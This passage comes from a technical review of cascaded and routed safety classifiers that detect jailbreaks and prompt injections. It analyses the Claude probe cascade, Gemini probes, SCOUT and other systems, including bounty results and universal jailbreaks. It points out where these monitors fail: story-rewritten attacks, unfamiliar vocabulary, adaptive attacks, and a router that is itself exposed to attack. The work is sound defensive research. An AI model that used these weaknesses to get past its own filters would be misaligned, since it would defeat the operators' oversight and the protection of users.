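Cunningham and colleagues ran the probe cascade on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The cascade escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the strong classifier and would have refused 0.05%. Refusing everything above the probe's threshold would have refused about 110 times as many exchanges.

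The probe cascade clearly saves compute, but the evidence that it is also harder to attack is weaker. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older filters, 5 in 569,000 on the first cascade and 1 in 198,000 on the probe cascade. At the first cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7, so finding one is unsurprising. Even at the older filters' rate, testers would have a 12% chance of finding one or none if attempts were independent. The bounties and some of the questions also differed between tests.

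Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, meaning attacks that work on most of the target questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The probe scores the exchange repeatedly as the answer grows, so an attack that looks harmless at first can still cross the threshold later.

### Trusting the cheap detector at both ends

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested a cascade with two thresholds on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the probe's score was very low or very high, they kept its label. For scores in between, they asked a language model whether the prompt was harmful and used its answer.

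They tried two ways of placing the band. The simpler one puts its edges at equal distances from the probe's usual threshold. The other chooses each edge separately, so the band can extend further on one side. This suits their measure of error, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the best cascade escalated 8% of prompts and had a lower weighted error than the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably refers to a cascade that escalates fewer prompts, since sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if all prompts were the same length.

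One likely reason the combination helps is that each detector did better on a different kind of attack. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

Escalating more than the best share of prompts raised the error again, as the rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues predicts, because further from the probe's threshold there are more prompts that the probe gets right and Flash gets wrong. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, as the second stage gave a worse cascade than Flash at every cost, even though Kramár and colleagues left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

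These comparisons are uncertain. Most of the error bars overlap, and Kramár and colleagues plotted the cascades by trying different thresholds on the test data, which can make the best one look better than it would on new prompts. They also say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### A cascade that saved calls but lost to the judge

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a newer system built on a 4-billion-parameter security model from Alias Robotics. The model can answer a question in two ways. A small added network, the decision head, gives a probability without writing any text. The model can also act as a judge and write out a verdict, which takes longer. The cascade uses the judge when the head's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, but too many attacks fall below this band.

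Mayoral-Vilches compared all three arrangements on 510 requests from WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught, out of 300 | Benign requests flagged, out of 210 | Requests sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision head alone | 264 | 13 | 0 |
| Judge alone | 289 | 30 | 510 |
| Cascade | 279 | 32 | 129 |

The cascade used the judge on a quarter of the requests, but it caught 10 fewer attacks than the judge alone and wrongly flagged 2 more benign requests. On two other tasks, the head took 6% and 10% as long as a written answer. At those ratios, the cascade would take 31% to 35% of the judge's time. The actual share could be higher because the judge writes at most eight tokens on this task.

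Outside the band, the cascade flags any request that scores above 0.2. This is unusual because a request that scores 0.25 is flagged without escalation, while a more suspicious one that scores 0.5 goes to the stronger detector. The table reports the head at a threshold of 0.3, so that row doesn't show how the cascade's first stage performs at 0.2.

In an earlier run on all 2,210 requests in the set, 2,000 of them harmful, the head alone caught about 1,910 harmful requests at a threshold of 0.2 and flagged 34 of the 210 benign ones. The cascade caught about 1,888 and flagged 31. Every request in the band scores above 0.2, so the judge could only clear requests that the head would have flagged. The judge processed about a third of all requests, and the cascade raised 3 fewer false alarms than the head alone but missed about 22 more harmful requests.

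The other 90 or so attacks that the cascade missed scored below 0.2 and never reached the judge, so even a perfect judge could not have brought the cascade above 1,910. The real judge caught 1,931 when it was run on every input. Improving the judge therefore couldn't have closed the gap, just as it can't raise the total in the 100,000-request example above 950.

The head's confidence was a useful guide to its errors when Mayoral-Vilches tested how well it recognised refusals in 600 chatbot responses. Escalating scores between 0.3 and 0.7 removed 15% of the cases, and the head's accuracy on the rest rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. Widening the band to 0.1–0.9 left only 60% of the cases, all of which the head classified correctly. These figures exclude the escalated cases, so the cascade's overall accuracy also depends on how accurately the judge classifies them.

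Results on five other tasks show how much the judge matters. The scores are accuracies, averaged over the two labels for the first three tasks.

| Task | Decision head | Judge | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerable source code | 84.1% | 88.8% | 90.2% |
| Finding phishing emails | 92.5% | 60.1% | 92.9% |
| Finding risky actions by AI agents | 73.7% | 77.4% | 75.4% |
| Checking findings from penetration tests | 83.3% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
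| Recognising a chatbot's refusals | 96.5% | 76.7% | 82.3% |

On source code, the head and the judge were similarly accurate but made different mistakes, so the cascade beat both, though it beat the judge by only about three or four of the 251 test cases. On phishing emails, the judge was poor, but the cascade called it only 8 times in 1,000, so its errors had little effect. On refusals, the judge missed about half of the refusals in the original test and was worse than the head, so escalation replaced a good detector with a bad one on the uncertain cases.

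An operator can check for this before building a cascade by running both detectors on the same labelled sample. The share of inputs that only the stronger detector gets right is the most that escalation can gain, and the share that only the weaker detector gets right is the most it can lose. If the first share is large, the operator has to check how much of it falls inside the band, since on WildJailbreak too much of it fell below the band.

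## Choosing among detectors with different strengths

Escalation helps when the later detector is better on the inputs that reach it. But many operators have detectors with different strengths. For example, ProtectAI v1 was good at detecting prompt injection, and NeMoGuard was good at detecting jailbreaks. The router then has to choose the right detector for each input, and an uncertainty signal alone is rarely enough for that.

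### Why one uncertainty value is not enough

Suppose 50 prompt injections and 50 jailbreaks all have the same entropy. Detector A catches 80% of injections and 10% of jailbreaks, while detector B catches 20% of injections and 90% of jailbreaks. A router that uses only entropy cannot treat the two kinds differently. Sending everything to A catches 45 attacks, and sending everything to B catches 55. A router that always identified the kind correctly would catch 85, and even one that was right 80% of the time would catch 71.

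The escalation rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues extends to this case. If ηₖ(x) is the probability that detector k is right about input x, and cₖ is the cost of running it, the router should choose the detector with the highest

ηₖ(x) − cₖ

Choosing among detectors requires a separate estimate for each one, and a detector's entropy can at best estimate its own η. Picking the most confident detector isn't safe, because a specialist may be confident about inputs it never learned to judge. If ProtectAI v1 was confident that the AdvBench jailbreaks it missed were benign, a router using this rule would often have accepted its wrong answers.

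An operator could also skip routing, run both detectors and flag anything that either one flags. In the example, this would catch about 87 attacks if the detectors' misses were independent, slightly more than perfect routing would catch. But it could also raise more false alarms, since two detectors that each flag 2% of benign requests could together flag 4%. Routing is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces false alarms or computation.

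### Three defended versions of one model

Abouzaid and colleagues use three versions of Llama 3 8B, which they call experts. One refuses to answer when its first-token entropy is too high, and another can refuse when its stated certainty is too low.

The remaining expert never refuses. It represents each token of the input as a list of numbers, and together these lists form a table X. A standard method, singular value decomposition, finds the direction v that accounts for most of the table. The expert then subtracts each token's component along that direction:

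X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ

For two tokens with the values (3, 1) and (3, −1), the dominant direction is the first coordinate. Subtracting it removes what the tokens share and leaves their difference, as (0, 1) and (0, −1). Abouzaid and colleagues argue that the dominant direction reflects frequent word sequences and sentence structures that attackers exploit.

The 31 features that the system collects fall into six groups:

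| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 | Word count, variety of words, share of capital letters |
| Entropy | 6 | Entropy, distance from the threshold, perplexity |
| Stated certainty | 7 | Probability of "I am sure", confidence in the answer |
| Representation | 3 | How much the subtraction changed the input's representation |
| Dataset | 5 | Which of four question sets the input comes from, or "other" |
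| Comparison of experts | 4 | Whether the experts agree, highest and lowest confidence |

A small neural network uses these features either to select one expert or to average all three. With averaging, it gives the experts weights that add up to 1, and the system combines their probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Suppose there are two possible labels and three experts give the correct one probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.51, just enough for the right answer. If the network instead selects a single expert, the answer is right by a wide margin when it picks the first and wrong when it picks either of the others. Averaging reduces the harm from a bad choice of expert, but it also lets weaker experts pull down the result when the network would have chosen well.

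### Fewer errors or more refusals

On questions from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time with no defence and 33.2% of the time with the best single expert. Averaging the experts lowered the rate to 29.9%, and selecting among them lowered it to 13.2%.

These figures make selection look far better than any one expert, but the systems differ in how often they answer at all. The expert that removes the dominant direction answered every question, while selection refused 81% of them. Abouzaid and colleagues calculate accuracy only on the questions that a system answered. Multiplying accuracy by the share answered gives the results for all attacked questions:

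| System | Reported attack success | Refused | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.5% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Entropy threshold | 43.6% | 56% | 25% | 18% |
| Trained certainty | 58.0% | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| Dominant direction removed | 33.2% | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| Averaging | 29.9% | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Selection | 13.2% | 81% | 17% | 2% |

Selection gave the fewest wrong answers, but also the fewest right ones. Refusing an altered message may count as a success for a filter that protects a chatbot, but it usually doesn't for a fact-checking service, because the question still has a right answer and one of the experts found it 76% of the time.

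The reported attack success rates are also hard to compare. They should count only wrong answers, but the rates for the entropy expert and for averaging are exactly 100% minus the refusal rate, which would count correct answers as successful attacks. The expert that never refuses has a reported rate of 33.2%, but its accuracy of 76.25% implies a rate of 23.75%. With the lower figure, averaging no longer looks better than the best expert.

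Some of the refusal rates can't be right as described. Selection passes on one expert's output, so it can refuse only if at least one expert refuses. The entropy expert refused 47.4% of attacked questions from HotpotQA, which require several steps of reasoning, and the certainty expert refused 22.5%. Selection could therefore refuse at most 69.9%, the sum of the two, but its reported rate is 90.0%. Either the experts behaved differently inside the combined system or "refusal" means something else there, so the calculated shares for averaging and selection are uncertain too.

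Results on unaltered questions are mixed. On FEVER, selection refused 14.1% of these questions and answered 95.1% of the rest correctly, or 81.7% of all questions. The expert that removes the dominant direction also answered 81.7% correctly, without refusing any. But on two sets of commonsense questions, selection refused fewer than 1 in 200 and still beat that expert by about 11 percentage points, so refusals can't explain the gain. The paper doesn't report how often the entropy and certainty experts refuse unaltered questions; it marks those rates "TBC".

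Two of the router's inputs would be hard to obtain in practice. The dataset features identify which question set an input came from, but real messages don't arrive with that label. One of the entropy features measures how far the altered text has drifted in meaning from the original, but a deployed system receives only the altered text. If it also had the original, a simple comparison would expose the attack. If the router used real values of this feature in the tests, the results overstate how well it would do in use.

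Abouzaid and colleagues also tested the system on subjects it had not trained on. With selection, the attack success rate was 33.0% on aerospace questions and 25.9% on climate questions, compared with 65.7% and 78.8% for the undefended model. They did not report results for each expert alone on these questions, so the improvement may come from one good expert rather than from routing.

Selection and averaging caught similar shares of the attacks against chatbots. On the SafeGuard prompt injections, selection flagged 90.4% and averaging 91.8%. But selection's overall accuracy was 82.7%, against 58.2% for averaging, which suggests that averaging raised many more false alarms. Both flagged about 97% of AdvBench, but that set contains only attacks, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100%.

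The system runs all three experts on every input, and none of the attacks in these tests targeted the selector.

### Predicting which detector will be right

A router can avoid running every detector if it can predict how well each one will do. In *Send a SCOUT First*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a router, SCOUT, to detect prompt injections in emails, web pages and other material that an AI agent reads. It has seven light detectors, including a keyword scanner and several small classifiers, and uses the language model GPT-4o as a judge. The light detectors take at most about 60 milliseconds, while GPT-4o takes about 1.5 seconds.

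GPT-4o was the most accurate detector overall but not the best on every kind of attack. Of 42 attacks meant to misuse an agent's tools, a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier caught all 42, while GPT-4o missed 9. Of 146 attacks hidden in long or complicated documents, DeBERTa missed 53 and GPT-4o missed 20.

SCOUT handles each request in four steps:

1. **Find similar examples.** Zhang and colleagues ran every detector on 400 labelled examples and recorded its verdicts and running times. For a new request, SCOUT finds the 10 examples with the most similar method of injection, whatever their topic.
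2. **Predict each detector's performance.** A language model with 4 billion parameters receives the request, a description of each detector and its records on the 5 nearest examples. It predicts whether the detector will be right and how long it will take.
3. **Take a vote.** SCOUT runs the light detectors that it expects to be right and combines their verdicts in a weighted vote.
4. **Escalate if the vote is split.** GPT-4o then decides, unless the predictor expects it to be wrong. If SCOUT expects no light detector to be right, the request goes straight to GPT-4o.

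The weight of a detector's vote depends mostly on how it did on similar examples:

w = 0.6 × (accuracy on the 10 similar examples) + 0.4 × (accuracy on all 400)

A detector that was right on 9 of the 10 similar examples and on 70% of all examples has a weight of 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82. In the main setting, the light detectors' vote is final only if one side has at least 87.5% of the total weight, which requires them to be nearly unanimous. With seven detectors of equal weight, one dissenter leaves the majority with 6/7, or 85.7%, so SCOUT escalates.

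A split vote is also evidence that the predictor has made a mistake. There are only two labels, so if two of the chosen detectors disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the predictor was wrong about that detector.

Zhang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 255 attacks and 195 benign inputs:

| System | Attacks missed | Benign inputs passed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa alone | 23.1% | 67.2% | 9 s |
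| GPT-4o on every input | 11.8% | 97.9% | 656 s |
| SCOUT, 55% of the vote needed | 10.6% | 79.5% | 87 s |
| SCOUT, 75% needed | 7.5% | 87.2% | 222 s |
| SCOUT, 87.5% needed | 6.3% | 92.8% | 395 s |

In the main setting, SCOUT made 30 errors and GPT-4o made 34. SCOUT missed 16 attacks and wrongly flagged 14 benign inputs, while GPT-4o missed 30 attacks and wrongly flagged 4 benign inputs. All 16 attacks that SCOUT missed caused a test agent to carry out the injected instruction.

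Which system is better depends on how common attacks are. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests are attacks, SCOUT would catch about 55 more of them than GPT-4o at these rates, but it would also flag about 5,000 more benign requests, or roughly 90 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught.

Nearly all the false alarms came from the light detectors. They classified 73 of the benign inputs without GPT-4o and wrongly flagged 13 of them, or 18%. Their vote on those 13 was clear enough to stop there, so disagreement could not be used to catch the errors. GPT-4o produced one false alarm on the inputs that reached it, but it missed 14 of the 16 attacks that got through.

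SCOUT escalated 63% of benign inputs and 53% of attacks. Most real traffic is benign, so the time saving in practice will probably be somewhat smaller than the 40% in this test.

### What the predictor adds

Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SCOUT one at a time to see which ones matter. Without the predictor, all the light detectors voted on every input, and the system missed 23 attacks (9.0%) instead of 16. It also took 463 seconds instead of 395, because detectors that were wrong about an input split the vote more often.

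A bad predictor can make the system miss more attacks than it would with no predictor. When a simple nearest-neighbour rule predicted which detectors would be right, the system missed 11.0% of attacks. The same language model without special training also missed 11.0% when it had the 5 example records, and 10.2% when it had none. The version without examples took 499 seconds, longer than the system with no predictor, so fewer escalations can't explain all of the extra misses.

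A gap of seven attacks is weak evidence for a system this complicated. Zhang and colleagues also chose the vote threshold and the 0.6 weighting using results on the same 450 inputs, so the gap may shrink on new inputs.

Most of the predictor's ability appears to come from training, and the records of similar examples seem to matter less than one would expect from the design. With a random 100 of the 400 examples, SCOUT still missed an average of 6.3% of attacks. Adding the 5 nearest records raised the untrained predictor's accuracy about the light detectors from 64.9% to only 65.5%, whereas training raised it to 73.9%. The training used 29,551 examples of how particular detectors had done on particular inputs.

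The check on GPT-4o also adds little. The predictor was 92.7% accurate at predicting whether GPT-4o would be right, but always predicting that GPT-4o would be right would have been 92.4% accurate.

Zhang and colleagues then tried a much simpler method, training the same 4-billion-parameter model to label inputs as attacks or benign without any routing. On the 450 inputs, it missed 2.4% of attacks and had an accuracy of 97.3%, compared with SCOUT's 93.3%. But on three other benchmarks, it missed between 53% and 75% of attacks. The case for SCOUT therefore depends on how it handles inputs unlike its training data.

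The next table covers those three benchmarks, with 1,000 inputs each and GPT-4o as the judge. SCOUT had an additional light detector in this test.

| Benchmark | Attacks missed, GPT-4o | Attacks missed, SCOUT | Benign passed, GPT-4o | Benign passed, SCOUT | Time, GPT-4o | Time, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 4.4% | 2.6% | 83.2% | 96.8% | 1,654 s | 309 s |
| IPI | 14.4% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 1,504 s | 915 s |
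| IHEval | 0.8% | 13.8% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 1,476 s | 524 s |

The gain is clearest on BIPIA, but BIPIA is also the most familiar of the three benchmarks. Several detectors and the predictor were trained on other parts of it, although Zhang and colleagues removed any overlap with the test inputs.

IHEval is a benchmark of conflicts between instructions with different levels of authority, such as an operator's rule and a line in a tool's output. SCOUT missed about 69 of its 500 attacks, while GPT-4o missed about 4. Most of the light detectors did little better than guessing. GPT-4o caught nearly every attack partly because it flagged so many inputs, including 37% of the benign ones, so SCOUT still had the higher overall accuracy. But an operator who cares mainly about missed attacks would have done much better with GPT-4o alone. The result also depends on which model is the judge. Switching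 to GPT-5.1 reduced missed attacks from 5.2% to 4.2%, but it also reduced the share of benign inputs passed from 81.4% to 76.4%.

SCOUT can choose only among the detectors it has, so it can't help much when all the light ones are poor. Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks on the router. The predictor is an obvious target because it is a language model that reads the suspicious text before any detector does.

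### Sending disagreement to specialists

A system can use a single uncertainty value to choose between detectors if the designer builds the detectors around that value. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (Jung and Lau, 2026) describes such a system for small colour photographs. A committee of 16 networks, eight with ordinary training and eight trained on slightly altered images, first labels each image. If the Jensen-Shannon disagreement among the networks is below a threshold, the system uses their average prediction. Otherwise, it uses four specialists.

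Jung and Lau trained the specialists on images that the committee had rejected because its members disagreed too much. Disagreement can direct images to the right place because there are only two destinations, and one of them exists to handle high disagreement. Disagreement alone would not be enough to choose among specialists in different kinds of attack.

The routed system correctly labelled 86.83% of a mix of clean, weakly altered and strongly altered images. Averaging all 20 networks without routing gave 78.44%, and the committee alone gave 67.20%. On weakly altered images, the routed system's advantage over averaging shrank to less than one percentage point, because half of the committee had been trained on such images.

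Disagreement can also be high for reasons unrelated to an attack. The committee rejected 86% of photographs from categories it had never learned and 90% of pictures of house numbers. Specialists in altered photographs would have no correct label for these images. The full system also checks the specialists for disagreement, but Jung and Lau tested only the committee on these images.

The system did well against direct attacks, but the test favours it. Jung and Lau assume an attacker who can submit images and see the resulting probabilities but doesn't know the networks or the routing. They approximated this attacker with the exact gradients of whichever group handled the original image, and kept attacking that group even after the altered image would have gone to the other. An attack on an image that the committee accepted could therefore cause it to be routed to the specialists, but the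 attack never targeted the specialists.

| Test | Average of all 20 networks | Routed system |
|---|---|---|
| Attack towards any wrong label | 23.95% | 63.02% |
| Attack towards a chosen wrong label | 29.17% | 48.76% |
| Attacks made on a different network | 89.31% | 86.06% |

The averaged system had no route to change, so the attack on it used the correct gradient throughout. This difference may explain part of the routed system's lead in the first two rows. Jung and Lau acknowledge that freezing the route can weaken the attack, and they leave attacks that account for route changes to future work. When both systems were tested on the same attack images, generated using a different network, the averaged system did better.

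The disagreement checks also worked poorly when the attack targeted a specific wrong label. They accepted 88.5% of the attacked images, and only 44% of those had the right label.

Routing saved little computation because all 16 committee networks have to run before the system can measure their disagreement. About 53% of the mixed images then went to the four specialists, so the average was about 18 network runs per image instead of 20.

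### Answer, reject or continue

Dymond, Stein and Gunn, in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty at inference time for early-exit power saving*, used two signals to choose among three actions within one network. Their image network has four exits, three partway through and one at the end, and each can produce a label. At each exit, the system follows these rules:

1. If the entropy is below a threshold, give the label and stop.
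2. Otherwise, measure the distance from the image's features to the 50th nearest training example. If it is above a threshold, reject the image and stop.
3. Otherwise, continue to the next exit.

The distance check distinguishes between two causes of high entropy. The system keeps processing an ambiguous image that resembles the training data, because more computation may resolve the ambiguity, but stops when an image is far from all the training data and more computation probably won't help. Dymond and colleagues needed this check because the entropies of ordinary and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily.

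However, the entropy rule comes first, so an image with a confident wrong label stops there and the system never measures its distance. Checking the distance first would avoid this but would require a neighbour search for every image.

Distance also tends to work best late in the network, when there is less computation left to save. On one set of unfamiliar photographs, its AUROC rose from 0.62 at the first exit to 0.85 at the last. House numbers were an exception, with an AUROC of 0.65 at the first exit, 0.95 at the second and 0.88 at the last.

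Dymond and colleagues measured the savings on test sets in which a one-step gradient attack had altered half the images. They set the distance threshold to accept 99% of ordinary validation images and compared the system with an early-exit network that uses only entropy. The largest saving at the same accuracy was 6.9% for ε = 0.1, 18.2% for ε = 0.2 and 26.1% for ε = 0.3.

These are large changes to an image. If both papers measure pixels from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 is about 25 times the limit at which CLIP was wrong on nearly every small photograph. The system therefore saves most on crude attacks. Dymond and colleagues leave more advanced attacks to future work.

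### What each router reads and what it saves

| System | Information used to route | What runs before the choice | Saving in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abouzaid and colleagues | 31 features of the text and the experts' results | All three experts | None |
| SCOUT | The input and each detector's record on similar inputs | A 4-billion-parameter predictor | 40% of the time needed to run GPT-4o on everything |
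| Jung and Lau | Disagreement among 16 networks | All 16 networks | About 9% of network runs, compared with averaging all 20 |
| Dymond and colleagues | Entropy and distance from the training data | The network up to the current exit | At most 26% of operations, with 1% of ordinary images rejected and strong attacks |

SCOUT saves time by predicting how well the detectors will do instead of waiting for all their answers, but its predictions about the light detectors were wrong about a quarter of the time. A predictor of this size makes sense only when the judge is slow. SCOUT's predictor takes about 25 milliseconds per request, which is negligible next to GPT-4o's 1.5 seconds but longer than most of the light detectors take.

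SCOUT and the selector of Abouzaid and colleagues both depend on labelled examples of where each detector succeeds. An operator has to collect new examples when attacks change, even if the detectors stay the same. Adding a detector is easier with SCOUT, since Zhang and colleagues only had to run the new detector on the 400 examples. But adding detectors didn't always help, because when they added two light ones to the original seven, the share of benign inputs passed rose from 92.8% to 94.9%, but missed attacks also rose, from 6.3% to 10.2%.

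## Setting the threshold, and errors that need no attacker

Every cascade and nearly every router compares a signal with a threshold that the operator chose using past data. If new inputs differ from that data, the system can escalate the wrong ones even when nobody is attacking it.

### Choosing the number

An operator can set the threshold based on the strong detector's capacity. If the detector can examine 5,000 of every 100,000 requests, the operator ranks 100,000 past requests by uncertainty, highest first, and sets the threshold just below the 5,000th value. This method needs no labels, but it doesn't show how many attacks are in that 5%.

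Setting a threshold from a false-positive budget requires a sample of benign inputs. Shi and colleagues used a budget of 1% for the perplexity filter on Gemini, allowing it to flag one in every hundred harmless emails. With a sample of 1,000 emails, such a threshold would depend on about ten unusual ones. Even if the true false-positive rate is exactly 1%, the next 1,000 harmless emails will typically produce 7 to 13 false alarms.

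The operator can also decide when to escalate by assigning a loss to each outcome. Suppose the loss is 20 for a missed attack, 1 for a false alarm and 0.1 for running the strong detector. If the strong detector is always right and a request has probability p of being an attack, the expected loss is 20p for letting it through, 1 − p for blocking it and 0.1 for escalating it. Escalation has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.005 and 0.9. An entropy threshold can't produce this band, because entropy is the same at p = 0.005 and p = 0.995. A threshold low enough to escalate a request at 0.005 would also escalate one at 0.995, which the system should block.

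Setting the threshold by an escalation target or a false-positive budget requires only the order of the scores. The cost method treats the scores as probabilities, so it works only if, for example, one in 200 requests that score 0.005 is an attack.

### What calibration adds

A detector is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure the mismatch, researchers usually group answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

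ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose one bin holds 60 of 100 answers, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 80%, and a second bin holds the other 40, with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 65%. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Temperature scaling, which Lee and colleagues tried on their small safety filter, is a simple correction. With two labels and a temperature T, the log-odds z give the probability

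p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The operator chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples outside the training data. If T is 2, an answer with log-odds of 4 drops from 98% confidence to 88%, and one with log-odds of 2 drops from 88% to 73%. If the detector is right 88% and 73% of the time on such answers, the new figures are accurate. But the order of the answers stays the same, so a rule that escalates the most uncertain 5% picks the same inputs as before, and a wrong answer that was among the most confident remains among them.

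When there are three or more labels, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by maximum probability. For example, if one input has probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, the model is slightly more confident about the first. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which leaves the first input's maximum at 0.50 and raises the second's to 0.63.

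Uddin and colleagues found that recalibrating their router's gate cut its calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of inputs it could send to the simple model by at most 2.5 percentage points. They conclude that this share depends mainly on how well the gate ranks inputs. Calibration mostly made the chosen threshold more stable across samples.

### When attacks are rare

Calibration also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the inputs are attacks. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that an input is an attack. If only 10 of 100,000 real requests are attacks, the odds for the same score are 9 × 10/99,990, or about 1 to 1,100. If attacks and benign requests each look as they did in the test, the operator can correct every score by multiplying its odds by the same constant, which again doesn't change the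 ranking.

When attacks are rare, almost all the requests that reach the strong detector are benign. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the first detector is uncertain about 5% of benign requests and 15% of attacks, but that only 10 of the 100,000 requests are attacks. It then escalates about 5,000 benign requests and one or two attacks. About 1 in 3,300 escalated requests is an attack, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall. If the strong detector catches 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the benign requests, it raises about 100 false alarms for every one or two attacks it catches.

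The operator will also struggle to notice what the cascade misses. In the earlier example, the first detector confidently passed 5% of attacks, which would let through one attack in every 200,000 requests. If the system receives 100,000 requests a day and a person checks 1,000 of the passed ones at random, they will find a missed attack about once every six months.

### Thresholds on different data

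Abouzaid and colleagues give separate entropy thresholds for seven of their nine datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Entropy threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Fact-checking | 1.62 |
| HotpotQA | Questions with several steps | 1.84 |
| SIQA | Questions about social situations | 1.94 |
| CSQA | Commonsense questions | 2.04 |
| SafeGuard | Prompt injection | 4.60 |
| AdvBench | Jailbreaks | 2.50 |
| DAN | Jailbreaks | 0.67 |

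If the values are in nats, 4.60 is the entropy of an even choice among about 100 tokens, and 0.67 is close to that of an even choice between two. An input with an entropy of 2 would count as adversarial under the DAN threshold and as normal under the AdvBench threshold, although both sets contain jailbreaks.

Messages to a live system don't come labeled with the dataset they resemble, so the system can't look up the right threshold. If it used 0.67 for every message, it would refuse many ordinary questions, because the thresholds for the question sets are all more than twice as high. If it used 4.60, it would accept nearly anything the other six thresholds were meant to stop.

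The right threshold can also change when the model is retrained on the same data. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes a cascade for photographs that Kenyan maize farmers take for crop insurance. A small network estimates the probability of damage, and the cascade uses that probability, rather than the network's uncertainty, to decide whether to run a second network. If the probability reaches the threshold, the second network decides whether the cause is drought or weeds. Otherwise, the cascade labels the crop healthy.

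Missing a damaged crop can cost a farmer a payout, so Hagbe and colleagues required the first network to catch at least 95% of damaged crops. After each pass through the training data, they looked for the highest threshold at which the network met this requirement on separate validation photographs and still recognised at least 40% of healthy crops. The threshold was 0.56 after the fourth pass and 0.19 after the thirtieth. An operator who installed the later network but kept 0.56 would have missed more than 5% of the damaged crops in the validation photographs.

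Hagbe and colleagues used the network from the fourth pass, but even with that network, a small change in the threshold mattered. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 kept about another 9% of all photographs from going to the second network, but the share of damaged crops missed rose from 2.6% to 7.1%.

When the researchers added noise, blur or colour changes to the first network's input, it also sent more photographs to the second network. The second network still received the clean originals, so the test does not show that this is safe for a farmer with a poor camera, who would have only the poor photograph to give both networks.

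### When the width of the band matters

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how much the width of the escalation band matters in a filter designed to run mostly on ordinary processors. The filter first checks each prompt against a list of text patterns. LightGBM, a collection of decision trees, then scores the remaining prompts using the frequencies of words and short character sequences. If a score falls in the escalation band around the middle of the range, Mamba-130M, a small language model that runs on a graphics processor, classifies the prompt. The researchers estimate that LightGBM costs $2.77 per million requests and Mamba $6.80.

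The margin in the next table is the distance from the middle of the band to either edge. With a midpoint of 0.5 and a margin of 0.15, inputs that score from 0.35 to 0.65 are escalated.

| Test data | F1 with a margin of 0.05 | F1 with a margin of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from familiar sources | 0.911 | 0.912 |
| The same jailbreaks with altered characters | 0.943 | 0.941 |
| Hate speech | 0.866 | 0.870 |
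| Personal data | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Toxic comments | 0.773 | 0.797 |
| Jailbreaks from unfamiliar sources | 0.478 | 0.573 |

The width made almost no difference on the first four sets. On familiar jailbreaks, the whole filter also scored lower than LightGBM alone, which had an F1 of 0.968. The text patterns probably caused most of this loss, because Majhi and colleagues got an F1 of only 0.909 when they combined the patterns with LightGBM and left out Mamba.

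Toxic comments were different because LightGBM's best threshold for them was 0.15. A margin of 0.15 around that threshold covers every score from 0 to 0.30, and the filter escalated 99.5% of the comments. The best thresholds for the seven datasets that Majhi and colleagues list ranged from 0.15 to 0.68, so a band that suits one dataset can exclude the best threshold for another.

The effect was largest on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Majhi and colleagues trained LightGBM on four collections of prompts and tested it on five others, which contained 3,196 attacks and 100 benign prompts. LightGBM gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data, so an attack in new vocabulary shows few signs of being an attack, and its score can be low rather than uncertain.

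The text patterns and LightGBM caught 889 of the attacks. Adding Mamba with the wider band raised the total to 1,286, or 40%. Majhi and colleagues write that LightGBM confidently labelled 72% of the attacks benign, but that figure includes 397 attacks that the filter escalated and Mamba then caught, so LightGBM can have confidently mislabelled at most 60%.

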